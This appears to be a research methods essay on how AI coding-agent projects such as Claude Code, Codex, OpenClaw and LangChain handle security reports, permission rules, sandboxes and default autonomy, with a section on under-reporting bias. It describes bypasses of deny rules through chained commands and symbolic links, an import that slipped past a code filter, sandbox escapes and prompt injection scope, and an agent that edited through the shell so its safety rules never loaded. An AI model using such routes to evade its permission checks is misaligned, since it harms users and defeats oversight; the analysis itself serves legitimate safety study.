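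John believes a language model handled his report and gave too much weight to an extreme example in it. The only evidence he offers is the reply's wording, and a hurried person could have made the same mistake.

According to Anthropic's manual as of October 2026, deny and ask rules apply when any part of a chained command matches them. One example uses the same Git command that John had tried to ban. The manual doesn't give a date or reason for the change, so his report may not have prompted it. Still, a researcher who recorded in March that Anthropic had refused to check whole chains would have been wrong by the autumn.

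The reply settled only that Anthropic would not treat this failure as a security vulnerability. Anthropic had treated a different deny-rule failure as a vulnerability and had already fixed it, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026). Among other complaints about rules that failed, theorydelta lists one as closed, one as open, one as stale and one as fixed in a later release. Reading only one of these threads would give a misleading impression of how Anthropic responds.

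Rules that handle chained commands badly also limit autonomy for people who want fewer interruptions. *Stop asking me* (2026) is a user's account of building templates with more than 80 patterns and adjusting them for a week, while Claude Code kept asking for permission to run chained commands. The user eventually replaced the patterns with one broad permission. The post now includes a warning that the prompts may have had another cause, since changing folders can also require permission.

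A copy of issue 31523 on SynapseAI recommends a similar remedy, replacing more than 150 rules with a handful that allow all shell commands and ask only about three destructive kinds. If ask rules had the same flaw as John's deny rules, commands of those three kinds could have run inside a chain without a prompt.

John complained about a weak safeguard, but his own script also makes a compromise. It lets through commands it can't analyse so that it doesn't block legitimate work. Claude Code asks the user when it can't fully parse a command, so in this case John's script gives the agent more autonomy than Claude Code does.

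### Refusals written in advance

When maintainers rule some kinds of report out of scope in a security policy, they reject those reports in advance. The policy is usually better evidence of the project's position than a single closing comment, because the maintainers wrote it deliberately and mean to apply it to everyone.

OpenClaw needed such a policy because of the volume of reports. Its founder counts 1,309 security advisories between 10 January and 30 April 2026, of which the project published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. It closed 95 of the 109 reports marked critical. According to the founder, the invalid reports included complaints that the agent runs commands and that a setting described as dangerous is dangerous.

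Some of these complaints may have been silly, but the setting they concern can still matter to users. OpenClaw's documentation calls its no-prompt default "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". A report that calls this default a security flaw is therefore closed without action, which doesn't settle whether the default is a good one. To argue that question, the person would have to file a feature request instead.

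OpenClaw's *Security Policy* describes approvals as guardrails that reduce accidental commands, not as a way to keep hostile users apart. Anthropic told John something similar about deny rules. Each project offers a control that helps owners avoid mistakes but declines to guarantee that the control will withstand an attack.

OpenClaw's policy has changed, so the researcher needs the version in force on the day a report closed. According to a copy of the policy, an older out-of-scope section, dating from 30 January, excluded prompt injection altogether. The later text excludes it only when the attack does not get past any other safeguard.

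OpenClaw's pages also contradict one another. The trust page says that "nothing is out of scope", but in October the *Security* page still pointed readers to a list of findings that the project closes without action. The trust page also says that commands outside an approved list need the user's approval by default. OpenClaw may not have updated the page, but a user who had read only that page would reasonably see the absence of prompts as a bug.

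**LangChain** is a library, so its policy divides responsibility between the project and the programmers who build on it. LangChain's *Security policy* tells them to limit permissions and consider a sandbox. LangChain's disclosure programme for its open-source code excludes theoretical problems, and generally excludes faults that appear only in unusual or deliberately insecure setups. *Responsible Disclosure* also excludes most gaps in best practice that have no demonstrated exploit. A missing approval step would often fall into that last group, since nothing has gone wrong yet.

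Years earlier, LangChain had moved every component with a published vulnerability into a separate experimental package. A 2024 version of LangChain's policy offered no reward for reports about that package and said LangChain would mark them as "interesting or waste of time". The move gave users a clear warning and made the main package safer. But the risky code still existed, and people had less reason to report its faults, so a drop in advisories for the main package would exaggerate the improvement.

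Some reasons for rejecting reports may become easier to find. In April 2026 a contributor to LangChain proposed adding documents, written by AI agents, that list possible threats to two of its packages, including findings that the project had investigated and dismissed. The documents would give researchers a record of decisions that might otherwise never appear in a public thread.

The next table applies the coding sheet's reasons to five of these exclusions and to the Aider proposal. The OpenClaw and LangChain rows describe types of report, so each may cover many submissions.

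| Project | Claim or proposal | Reason for declining |
|---|---|---|
| Aider | Auto-approve mode should still ask about risky commands | By design: these users often aren't supervising |
| OpenClaw | Running commands without prompts is a vulnerability | By design: the project chose this for a single trusted owner |
| OpenClaw | Pairing a device should add a second approval for each command | Possible another way: the device has its own approval settings |
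| OpenClaw | Planted text can manipulate the agent, with no other safeguard bypassed | Out of scope |
| OpenClaw | An option labelled dangerous weakens the defaults | By design: the owner turned it on |
| LangChain | A best practice is missing, with no demonstrated exploit | Out of scope |

Most of these answers leave the risk with whoever configures the agent. They give that person a good deal of control but assume that the person knows which protections are off. None of the answers says that safety doesn't matter or that a proposed safeguard wouldn't work.

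A project can also reject an option by removing it. This may leave no closed request, so a search of closed issues alone could miss the decision. Vaughan traces two such removals in OpenAI's Codex to merged pull requests. One deprecated "full-auto", an option for working with fewer interruptions, and the other retired the stricter "untrusted" policy.

### Pull requests that maintainers call slop

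Maintainers increasingly reject code because they think an AI wrote it carelessly. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests with "slop" or a similar term in the title or a label. Removing false matches left 1,786 pull requests from 76 repositories, up to the end of July 2026. Only 11 had merged, and half of the rejected ones closed within about six hours.

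According to the abstract, most of these pull requests had no stated reason for the flag or closure. But the paper's table lists 439 without a reason, about 25% of the 1,779 that were still available to read. The true share could be higher because some pull requests have no code. One pull request can have several codes, yet the table's codes add up to only 1,760, so at least 19 pull requests have none. "At least a quarter" is therefore safer than "most".

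Two projects, Hugging Face's Transformers (a library for AI models) and Click (a tool for building command-line programs), supplied 745 of the pull requests and 339 of the 439 that were closed without a stated reason. About 46% of their pull requests had no stated reason, compared with roughly 10% in the other 74 repositories. An unexplained closure may therefore reflect one team's habits more than the proposal itself.

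Raskin and colleagues suggest that maintainers may be tired of explaining themselves, have a policy of not replying, or have discussed the matter in private. The data aren't enough to tell which of these explanations apply.

Where maintainers did give reasons, many had little to do with the merit of the change. They cited a breach of the project's AI policy in 141 cases, only an AI-like appearance in 117, and the author's profile in 82. They came closer to judging the proposal itself when they called the change pointless, in 92 cases, or speculative, in 46, which includes features that nobody had discussed beforehand. In 12 cases, maintainers used at least part of the rejected work in a new pull request.

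If a maintainer closes a proposed approval prompt as slop, the coder should record "declined" and leave the maintainer's view of approval prompts blank unless a comment discusses them. Coders should also treat stated reasons with some caution. Raskin and colleagues warn that maintainers may give a respectable explanation, such as a broken guideline, for a decision based on quick intuition. The researchers report no measure of agreement for these reasons, though they do for simpler facts such as who closed the pull request.

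## Reading merged fixes: which safeguards were adopted, and at what cost

A merged fix is stronger evidence than a closing comment, but maintainers sometimes merge a safeguard they don't believe in, ship it switched off, or have to repair it a few months later. To check for these problems, the researcher follows the fix from the first public report through the discussion, the pull request and the first release that contains it, then looks for later reports that it failed. The researcher can compare fixes using four measures.

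| Measure | How to take it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Time to fix | Days from the first report to the first release with the fix | Using the advisory's date, which may be much later |
| Default or option | Compare what a new user gets before and after, with no settings changed | Counting an optional setting as a new default |
| What broke | Read the release notes, then the issues filed in the following weeks | Assuming that a fix without complaints cost nothing |
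| Whether the fix held | Search later advisories and commits for the same feature | Stopping at the merge |

The commit containing a fix can be hard to find. GitHub's advisory interface doesn't supply it, so for *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked up OpenClaw's fixes in OSV.dev, another public vulnerability database. They treated the version just before each fix as the vulnerable code. They could not find the fix for 130 of 602 advisories, even though OpenClaw's code and history are public.

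### Separate approvals for each command in Codex

By late January 2026, a user had reported that Codex's approval prompt showed only the first of two joined commands. On 18 February, *feat(core): plumb distinct approval ids for command approvals* (Lin, 2026) gave each approval request its own identifier, so that one line of shell commands could produce several requests. The commit message doesn't mention the user's report, so the two may be unrelated.

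According to *Codex CLI Approval Framework*, a third-party guide, approving one command in a multi-step line used to approve all the later ones, and version 0.104.0 ended this. However, Lin's message describes "upcoming" support for checking each part of a command, which depends on a modified version of the command interpreter zsh. The new identifiers were only preparation for that support. The companion pull request, which connected Codex to the modified zsh, appears in OpenAI's notes for version 0.105.0. A researcher who relied on the guide would date the safeguard at least one release too early, and might assume it protected people whose shell didn't support it.

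The new checks soon needed repairs. OpenAI's changelog *codex cli* lists pull request 12800, which enforced the sandbox's limits on commands run through the modified shell, and 12809, which kept the approvals for parts of a command "deterministic". The pull request titles don't show how often either fault occurred or whether it affected anyone outside OpenAI.

Lin's example joins three ordinary commands that check a project's state, search its text and run its tests. A user might now get three approval prompts instead of one, unless permission rules already allow some of the commands. This gives more control to people who read the prompts but adds clicks for people who are already tired of them.

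### LangChain and model-written code

LangChain's record covers a longer period and includes several attempts to fix the same problem. In early 2023, users filed issues 814 and 1026 about an arithmetic component that ran Python code written by the model. Anyone who could influence the question could make the component run other code on the computer running LangChain. GitLab's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) links both issues and a pull request, and rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10.

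The time to fix is unclear even here. GitLab lists versions up to 0.0.131 as affected, which suggests that later ones are safe, but in May 2026 it still reported in the same record that no solution was available. *Impact of remote-code execution vulnerability in LangChain*, a July 2023 blog post by a programmer whose project used LangChain, also criticizes the lack of an official mitigation since April. Comparing the component's code in successive releases would settle the matter.

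The blogger was responding to CVE-2023-36258, a newer warning about the same kind of flaw. An open pull request proposed restricting model-written code by disallowing imports (which load other code), blocking certain functions and limiting the running time. The blogger thought this was a good first step but expected LangChain to need a proper sandbox eventually.

In October, GitLab's *CVE-2023-44467* (2023) described a way around the fix, using an import that the filter didn't prohibit. The July proposal was supposed to disallow imports, so either the maintainers merged something narrower or the check missed a case. Only the merged code can show which. By mid-2024 the filter's list of forbidden functions had five names on it. Such a list doesn't block functions it leaves out, and a harness's filter for shell commands has the same weakness.

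GitLab files the October flaw under langchain-experimental, the package where LangChain had moved its risky components, so a search for the main package's advisories could miss it. The version numbers are also confusing, because the description says that LangChain before 0.0.306 is affected, while the affected-versions field refers to langchain-experimental up to 0.0.14.

The next safeguard was an opt-in step. GitLab's *CVE-2024-38459* (2024) reports that the experimental package gave access to a Python REPL, a tool that runs whatever Python code it receives, without first requiring the programmer to opt in. It attributes the flaw to an incomplete fix for an earlier one, CVE-2024-27444. Version 0.0.61 required programmers to set an option called `allow_dangerous_code` before using the affected features. This changed the default and presumably stopped some existing programs from working until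 their owners added the option.

Two of these advisories therefore describe an earlier fix as incomplete. Later advisories refer to earlier ones, but the April 2023 record doesn't mention the later problems, so a researcher should start with the newest advisory for a feature and work back. The 2024 advisory also isn't evidence of whether the opt-in is still required. To find out, the researcher has to check the option's default value in the latest release of the experimental package.

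#### A safeguard its maintainers didn't believe in

LangChain also removed the REPL from langchain-community, a package of shared integrations, in pull request 22904. GitHub numbers pull requests in order, and the opt-in fix is number 22860, so the removal probably dates from the same month, June 2024.

Yurtsev and Friis, in *community[major], experimental[patch]: Remove Python REPL from community*, write that the REPL is "not a bug in the code or an actual security risk" and that they removed it to "appease blanket security policies". They say those policies only check for the presence of `exec`, the Python function that runs text as code. Programs that import the REPL from the old location now fail, with an error message that cites security scanners and recommends the experimental package.

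By the maintainers' own account, moving the tool did not improve safety, since it remained available elsewhere and programmers only had to change where they imported it from. A count of merged safeguards would therefore overstate the gain in safety. The move may still have helped a little, because anyone who wants the tool must now install a package with "experimental" in its name.

The complaint about scanners is believable. Zhang, Li and colleagues ran their own scanning rules on OpenClaw's current code and checked 50 of the warnings by hand. Only 6 were real problems. The rules were designed to miss as little as possible, so other scanners may raise fewer false alarms.

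#### Who bears the risk

An option with "dangerous" in its name makes whoever sets it responsible for the results. That is reasonable when programmers run the agent on their own machines and files and know what text the model will read. They can turn the feature on for an experiment and accept the consequences.

But many programmers use LangChain to build services for other people. Those users never see the option, even though the server may hold their data. The July blog post warned most strongly against letting users' input reach these components. A programmer may also have copied the option from a tutorial because the example wouldn't run without it.

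Even so, the opt-in is better than the silent default it replaced. A colleague reviewing the program can search for the option and ask why it is there, which is much harder when the risk is built into the default. When classifying such a fix, the researcher should record who sets the option and who would suffer the damage. If these are different people, the fix has given the programmer control without making users much safer.

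### Two flaws in Claude Code's deny rules

A symbolic link is a small file that points to another file. In October 2025, GitLab's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025) reported that Claude Code could read a file the user had forbidden it to read, if it had access to a symbolic link to that file. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.120. In February 2026, GitLab's record of CVE-2026-25724 described nearly the same failure, fixed in version 2.1.7.

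The first flaw has a severity score of 6.5 (medium) and the second 7.5 (high). The scores differ only because the scorers judged that an attack using the first flaw requires the user to do something, while an attack using the second does not. The higher score therefore doesn't show that the problem had grown.

It is harder to say whether the first fix held. The second record lists every version before 2.1.7 as affected, including those with the first fix. Anthropic may have missed a route, a later change may have reopened one that the first fix had closed, or the listed range may be too broad. With LangChain, a researcher could compare the code before and after the fix, because the June 2024 advisory links to the pull request, the commit and a comparison of the two releases. The Claude Code records link only to advisories, the finder's write-up and the project's GitHub page, which doesn't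 contain the program's source. Nobody outside Anthropic can use these links to check whether the first fix covered every tool, or whether Anthropic added a test to stop the flaw from returning.

The time to fix is also missing. Both finders reported privately through HackerOne, so the 126 days between the two advisories don't show how quickly Anthropic responded to either report. Finders sometimes publish a timeline afterwards, and the write-up on the second flaw is the obvious place to look for one.

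*Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) states that by November, Claude Code was supposed to check a link's target against both allow and deny rules. Soldani verified this against Anthropic's documentation for version 2.1.322, which describes the intended behaviour but does not show that it works in every case.

#### Is the line consistent?

Anthropic treated these two failures as vulnerabilities, but in March it declined John's report about chained commands and called deny rules a convenience. Anthropic may be promising security only where it can deliver it, which would explain both decisions. When Claude Code's own tools open a file, the harness can check where a link leads and enforce the rule reliably, but with a shell command it can check only the command's text.

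The release notes make this hard to sustain. Anthropic's *Changelog* labels three changes in version 2.1.113, from 17 April, as "Security". One makes deny rules for shell commands recognise a forbidden command when certain other programs launch it. This is the kind of text matching that Anthropic had described as a convenience weeks before. The same release fixed a fault that let commands run outside the sandbox without a prompt. That fault sounds at least as serious, but its entry has no "Security" label. The label is also missing from an entry a week earlier for a fix to what the notes call a command injection vulnerability.

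A label in the release notes is a weaker commitment than an advisory, so Anthropic could still be following a consistent rule when it decides whether to publish advisories. But its public wording is inconsistent, and users of a closed-source program have little other evidence when they decide how far to trust a deny rule.

Deny rules also have an exception that most users probably don't know about. According to Anthropic's page on permission modes, deny rules block actions in every mode. Soldani points out that an installed mod, an add-on that runs inside Claude Code, can approve an action that a deny rule refuses. This applies to individual accounts on machines that no organisation manages, and to sessions running on an API key. On managed machines, the deny rule still takes precedence. The two statements are consistent because a mod isn't a mode, but someone who had read only Anthropic's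 page would expect stronger protection than they have.

### Moving the defaults in 2026

Release notes also record changes that nobody reported as a flaw, and these can matter more to most users. On 16 April, Anthropic stopped Claude Code from prompting for some read-only commands and for commands that begin by moving into the project folder. Such prompts may have bothered the user who wrote *Stop asking me*. Anthropic released the stricter deny rules a day later. Reading only one of these releases would give the wrong idea of how the product was changing.

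The largest change was to the default mode. In March, Anthropic called Claude Code's default "purposefully conservative" because it asked before every file write and shell command. By November, the default was auto mode, in which a second model, rather than the user, reviews actions. No single announcement covers the whole change, and one step appears only in a weekly digest, Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026).

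| When | What changed | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | Auto mode starts as an optional preview on the Team plan | Anthropic, launch post |
| 16 April | It no longer needs a special option at startup | Anthropic, version 2.1.111 |
| 18–22 May | It reaches the Pro plan | Anthropic, weekly digest |
| July | The old default mode gets the name "Manual" | Anthropic, version 2.1.200 |
| 10 July | Auto mode becomes available to all users | Anthropic, updated launch post |
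| 14 August | It becomes the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans | Anthropic, announcement |
| By November | It is the default for interactive sessions on every plan and provider, from version 2.1.283 | Anthropic, manual |

The July renaming can mislead people who read old threads, because users who reported being in "default" mode before then meant the mode that asks. The settings file still uses the value `default` for that mode, so a person who sets the mode to `default` today gets the mode that asks, which isn't the current default.

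Anthropic lets existing users keep a starting mode they chose themselves, though it asks some of them once whether to switch. Explicit ask rules still produce a prompt. But in auto mode, Claude Code ignores allow rules broad enough to permit almost any command, because they would let the agent skip the review. The reviewer may therefore block commands that users had approved in advance to avoid interruptions. These allow rules take effect again when the user leaves auto mode.

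From version 2.1.302, automated runs without a person present also start in Manual mode unless their owner chooses otherwise, and Claude Code denies any action that needs approval and hasn't received it in advance. Some of these runs could previously start in auto mode, so a job that used to finish might now fail. In November, Anthropic also changed auto mode for certain users who had turned off telemetry, the reporting of usage data. If Anthropic's server can't check an action, Claude Code now asks or refuses instead of falling back on a built-in check. These users can restore the fallback with a setting.

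The new default gives the agent more autonomy and the user fewer decisions. Its effect on safety depends on whether the reviewing model catches more than a tired person would, and the release notes don't contain evidence of that. They do show that Anthropic closed one gap before the August switch. As of version 2.1.207, auto mode no longer reads its configuration from a settings file in the project folder.

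Some users got stricter options at the same time. In late October, Anthropic added a setting that stops the built-in tools from writing outside the working folders, whatever the mode. A week later, it added another that denies an action instead of prompting and lets the agent continue, which is close to what Hedi_Ghediri had asked Cursor for. Both settings are optional, so they show what Anthropic is willing to support but not what it thinks most people should have.

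#### Codex's published reviewer policy

Codex has a similar reviewer, but it began as an option, and the user was the reviewer by default. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it handles only requests to cross the sandbox boundary and doesn't expand what the sandbox allows. Actions the sandbox already permits, including most edits inside the project, run without review.

OpenAI keeps the reviewer's instructions in the open Codex repository. This is unusually useful to researchers because each policy change leaves a dated commit showing which words OpenAI added or removed. Users can replace the policy with their own, within limits set by their organisation. Anthropic documents what its reviewer blocks by default, but outsiders can't inspect the code that implements this. Even with a public policy, researchers can't reliably predict the reviewer's decisions, because a model applies the policy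 and OpenAI warns that the model can make mistakes.

Codex stops the current turn after the reviewer refuses three actions in a row, or ten of the last 50 it reviewed. The user can approve a refused action for one retry, which goes back to the reviewer. The reviewer takes the user's approval into account but can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. To run the action anyway, the user has to change the policy or switch the reviewer off.

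### Counting OpenClaw's advisories

OpenClaw has published far more security advisories than most projects of its age, though the number depends on the date and on what the writer counts.

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) counted 470 advisories between 31 January and 15 April, in three waves of 73, 150 and 247. *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking* (Gooding, 2026) found 255 on the project's page in March.

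| Up to | Published advisories | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| 16 February | 73 | Suwansathit and colleagues |
| 28 February | 223 | Suwansathit and colleagues |
| 10 March | 255 | Gooding |
| 15 April | 470 | Suwansathit and colleagues |
| 30 April | 535 | OpenClaw |
| 15 May | 602 | Zhang, Li and colleagues |

Zhang, Li and colleagues could match 446 of the 602 advisories to usable code from before the fix. They could not recover a fix for 130, and the files for another 26 contained no code in the two languages they were scanning. Any study of how the flaws arose therefore covers about three quarters of the advisories, and the missing quarter may not resemble the rest. The project and GitHub's reviewers had rated 146 of the 446 as high or critical severity.

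Weak code is part of the explanation, since OpenClaw accepted these reports and closed hundreds of others as invalid. Suwansathit and colleagues trace many of the accepted reports to a few design choices, such as checking trust separately in each part of the program and judging commands by their text. One such bad assumption can produce dozens of advisories, so there are fewer separate mistakes than advisories, though correcting the design takes more work than the total suggests.

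**Close scrutiny** also raises the count. OpenClaw gained more than 200,000 stars within weeks of its January relaunch, before it had a mature process for handling reports. AISLE, a security company, says its AI system found 15 of the first 73 flaws in a couple of weeks. If AISLE had examined another project instead, OpenClaw's total would probably have been lower and the other project's higher, even though the quality of both would have been the same. AI tools have made such scrutiny easier. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimates in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week, and says that some now get hundreds at once.

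**Open disclosure** also affects how safe a project looks. A maintainer can publish an advisory on GitHub alone, but a CVE number, which most company security tools rely on, has to come from an outside body or an authorised organisation. Gooding reports that a security firm listed 170 OpenClaw advisories without a CVE number, out of just over 200 at the time. When the firm offered to help, one maintainer replied that GitHub's advisories were "fine at this stage, thanks". A search of the CVE database that month would have missed those 170 advisories and made OpenClaw look several times safer. Fixing flaws quietly and mentioning them only in the release notes would have had the same effect.

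Akhond and colleagues found 180 issues in the public tracker that described a concrete security concern, less than a third of the number of advisories published by May.

A researcher could separate these explanations by having the same team spend the same number of days on two projects and comparing the results. It would be easier to follow the rate of advisories over time. OpenClaw published about 12 a day in late February, 5 a day from March to mid-April, and just over 4 a day in the month after that. This is consistent with a burst of attention that faded, but 4 a day is still a lot, and a falling rate can also mean that reviewers have lost interest. Counting how many advisories concern code already fixed under an earlier advisory would better show whether the project is improving. None of these totals is a count of unpatched flaws. Gooding mentions that one public tracker of OpenClaw's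 advisories added the versions containing each fix because readers were making that mistake.

The fixes also made OpenClaw less useful for some people, which advisory counts don't show. OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, writes that the project tightened its lists of allowed commands and accepted that some features would stop working for people whose setup had been fine. In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), the maintainers say that users complained whenever they restricted the agent's workspace, and that leaving it unrestricted risked security incidents. By Steinberger's account, most of the hardening protects against threats that arise when several people share an agent, which most users never do. Those users lost some convenience to benefit the companies that now run OpenClaw in production.

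## Estimating what the record leaves out

Reporting bias arises when some events and people are more likely than others to produce a public report. OpenClaw's users complained when the maintainers restricted the agent's workspace, but anyone whose files a restriction saved probably never knew and had nothing to post. Reading more threads doesn't correct this bias, because the missing events never reached the tracker. A researcher can still work out which way the bias shifts a conclusion and how strong the bias would have to be to overturn that conclusion.

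### From an event to a public thread

A harmful event enters a study only if someone notices the harm, traces it to the agent and thinks it worth reporting. That person then has to report it in public, in a language the researchers read, and the thread has to stay online until the researchers download it.

| Filter | What tends to be missing | Likely effect on conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the harm | Leaked secrets, small wrong edits | Agents look safer than they are |
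| They trace it to the agent | Damage that surfaces weeks later, often after unattended work | Autonomy looks safer |
| They think it worth reporting | Losses that users blame on their own settings, prompts that prevented harm | Auto-approve modes look safer and prompts look less useful |
| They report it in public | Serious vulnerabilities, problems inside companies | Annoyances look more important than dangers |
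| The researchers can read it | Posts in other languages | Unclear |
| The thread survives | Rejected proposals, repeated complaints | Demand for user control looks weaker |

Among the reports Zhong and colleagues studied that show when the user noticed the harm, 10% describe a late discovery and 8% a user who never found out. Security researchers reported the cases in that 8%, which typically involve silent theft of passwords or keys. If neither the user nor a researcher notices a leak, nobody reports it, so the real share of unnoticed harm is probably higher.

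Yan (2026), in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, used public issues about Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI to reconstruct 30 episodes in which users lost control of an agent. No reporter described noticing a problem before the action began, and in 16 episodes the person noticed only after damage had occurred. But Yan included an episode only if it had real consequences, and a user who read a prompt, saw a dangerous command and refused it would have had none to report. The lack of such reports is therefore weak evidence about how often prompts work, and Yan warns that the counts don't measure how common these losses of control are.

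One of Yan's cases shows how delay makes harm harder to trace. A Claude Code user kept safety rules in a subfolder, and the rules loaded only when the agent opened a file with a particular tool. The agent edited files through the shell instead, and a corrupted file reached version control and the backups before anyone noticed. This user worked out the cause, but another might have blamed a colleague or a faulty disk, especially if the agent had been working alone overnight.

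The effect of the language filter is harder to assess. Asgari et al. and Shah et al. both excluded issues that weren't in English. People who have difficulty reading English may also find it harder to judge an English approval prompt. If so, the remaining threads overstate how well prompts work, but these studies didn't test that.

Posted threads can also disappear. Maintainers can switch off pull requests for a whole project, which also hides existing ones, according to GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026). GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) announced that maintainers would soon be able to delete individual pull requests, and IT Brief UK reported in May on an archiving tool that removes closed ones from public view. A study of user control needs rejected proposals, so researchers should save copies early. When bots close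 complaints as duplicates, the text stays in place, but a study that excludes duplicates will still miss it.

### People who seldom post

Satisfied users are the largest group missing from issue trackers, and they favour different levels of autonomy. Some have run an agent without approval prompts for a year and lost nothing, while others see a few prompts a day and don't mind. Their absence makes both full autonomy and the existing safeguards look worse than they are.

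Company users often have a support contract or an internal help desk, and an administrator may have chosen their settings. They take their complaints to support staff or the administrator, so public threads probably understate the demand for central control, such as a rule that employees can't switch off.

Filing an issue is harder for non-programmers. In *Contributing*, its guide for Codex contributors, OpenAI asks for steps to reproduce the bug, the software version, logs and, if available, an analysis of the cause. Someone who uses an agent to sort invoices may not know how to supply any of this, or how to read the shell command in an approval prompt. Most people who file issues can at least try to read the command, so trackers probably make approval prompts look more useful than they are to everyone else.

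Agents sometimes harm people who don't use them, such as a customer whose records leak or a colleague whose work disappears. These people often don't know that an agent was involved, let alone which one. They also don't benefit from the time the agent saves, so they would presumably put more weight on safety than its users do.

### How much under-reporting would change the answer

The effect on a percentage follows from a short formula. Let *N* be the true number of harms of some kind and *r* the reporting rate, the chance that one such harm ends up in the study. The observed share *s* of kind *i* is

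$$s_i = \frac{N_i\,r_i}{\sum_j N_j\,r_j}$$

The sum runs over all kinds of harm. Rearranging gives the true share for any assumed set of reporting rates:

$$\frac{N_i}{\sum_j N_j} = \frac{s_i/r_i}{\sum_j s_j/r_j}$$

The accuracy of the observed shares depends only on the ratios between the reporting rates for different kinds of harm. If users report one in ten harms of every kind, or one in ten thousand, the shares are still correct, but the total is far too low.

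Leaked secrets made up 17% of the file harms that Zhong and colleagues counted, and overwriting and deletion made up the other 83%. Suppose people are only a fifth as likely to report a leak as to report one of the other harms. There would then be 85 leaks (17 × 5) for every 83 cases of overwriting or deletion, so leaks would make up about 51% of all file harms.

| Reporting rate for leaks, compared with other harms | True share of leaks |
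|---|---|
| Twice as high | 9% |
| The same | 17% |
| Half | 29% |
| A fifth | 51% |
| A tenth | 67% |

This is a sensitivity test, not an estimate, because nobody has measured the ratio. But a fifth isn't an extreme assumption. The reporting rate is the product of the chances of passing each filter, so a leak that is half as likely to be noticed and, once noticed, two fifths as likely to reach the public record is a fifth as likely to be reported.

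The first row is also possible. The 17% includes both real incidents and demonstrated exploits, which may have had no victim. Security researchers deliberately look for leaks, but few people try to show that an agent can overwrite an essay. Recalculating the share from incidents alone would remove most of this effect.

The choice of safeguards depends on how much of the harm comes from leaks. If leaks are a sixth of the harm, a way to undo changes would deal with most of the rest. If they are half, undo is much less useful, and limits on network access and on reading secret files become more important.

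### Ranking products without usage figures

Zhong and colleagues collected 97 reports about Claude Code and 61 about Codex. These counts would imply that Claude Code is about 1.6 times as dangerous only if people used the two products equally and reported their problems equally often. If Claude Code ran three times as many sessions, with the same reporting rate, it would have about half as many harms per session as Codex.

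Dividing by the wrong total can also reverse the ranking. By mid-December 2025, Claude Code's tracker had 14,804 issues and Codex's had 3,883, according to Zhang, Uddin and colleagues. That gives 6.6 reports of file damage per thousand issues for Claude Code and 15.7 for Codex. This ranking is no better than the first, because people file issues about many subjects, including prices and fonts, the collection dates differ, and some of the reports came from outside GitHub.

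A single product name can cover several components. OpenAI's *Open Source* directs bug reports about all Codex components, including closed-source ones, to one GitHub repository. A count of "Codex" issues can therefore mix reports about the command-line tool with reports about the editor extension, which may handle approvals differently.

Comparing settings has the same problem. Users were auto-approving actions in 80 of the 290 reports (28%). If half of all sessions ran that way, an auto-approved session would be less than half as likely to produce a report as any other session. If only a tenth did, it would be more than three times as likely. A useful comparison needs the number of sessions for each product, version and permission mode, which the tracker doesn't contain.

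### Flaws that people report in private

Private reporting keeps many of the most serious flaws out of the public tracker until they are fixed. *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes the process on GitHub. A maintainer opens a private draft advisory, discusses the flaw there, prepares the fix in a temporary private copy of the code, and then publishes the advisory. OpenAI likewise asks people, in its guide for Codex, not to report vulnerabilities in public issues.

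Reporting security flaws privately is sensible, since a public report of an unfixed flaw also informs attackers. But as a result, the tracker at any given time has plenty of complaints about prompts and few reports of the worst flaws in the safeguards. A researcher who reads only issues will probably conclude that users suffer more from interruptions than from weak protection. Reading security advisories as well adds the published flaws but not the private discussion, which might show whether the maintainers considered a safer default and rejected it as too inconvenient.

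Advisories also need filtering. Of the 288,604 in GitHub's database in August 2025, GitHub had reviewed only 23,563, about 8%. The others were awaiting review, concerned software outside the package systems GitHub covers, or didn't describe a valid vulnerability. Using only the reviewed advisories avoids the errors in the rest but also drops some real flaws.

The reviewed advisories are also spread very unevenly across repositories. For *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) downloaded 35,774 of them on 23 September 2026 and matched most to 7,739 repositories. Most repositories had one advisory, and hardly any had close to the average of about four. OpenClaw had the most, with 629, followed by TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, with 421.

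Like OpenClaw's earlier totals, these counts depend on scrutiny and openness as well as code quality. OpenClaw's September figure is only 27 higher than the 602 published advisories that Zhang, Li and colleagues counted in mid-May, perhaps because GitHub had not yet reviewed the later advisories.

### Reports written with AI

AI tools are changing who files reports and what the reports contain. In *Copilot or Culprit?*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied 120,918 bug reports filed between January 2024 and September 2026 in 101 open-source projects. They chose 100 of the projects at random from 376 popular ones and added the Linux kernel. Two language models labelled every report separately and three people settled the disagreements, so an error could remain where both models made the same mistake.

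Signs of AI involvement appeared in 3,000 reports. Their share rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026, and reached 11.1% that September. These figures are probably underestimates, since they depend on the reporter admitting to using AI or a maintainer suspecting it. In most of the 3,000 reports, AI had helped with a bug that a person had found, but in 396 it had found the bug itself.

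About 70% of the AI-assisted reports came from ordinary use of the software, compared with 66% of reports without known AI involvement and only 14% of the AI-discovered reports. About half of the AI-discovered reports came from reading the source code. A rise in reported sandbox holes may therefore reflect more models reading the code, with no change in what happens to users. Fewer than a fifth of the AI-discovered reports received a reply from a maintainer within 30 days, so their closure is often not evidence of whether the claim was right.

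AI-involved reports were more complete than others but no more likely to be correct. Among the reports that maintainers decided, the share they confirmed differed by only 0.37 percentage points after adjusting for project and date. Maintainers rejected 23.53% of the AI-generated reproducers (steps or small programs that trigger the bug), compared with 5.14% of the others.

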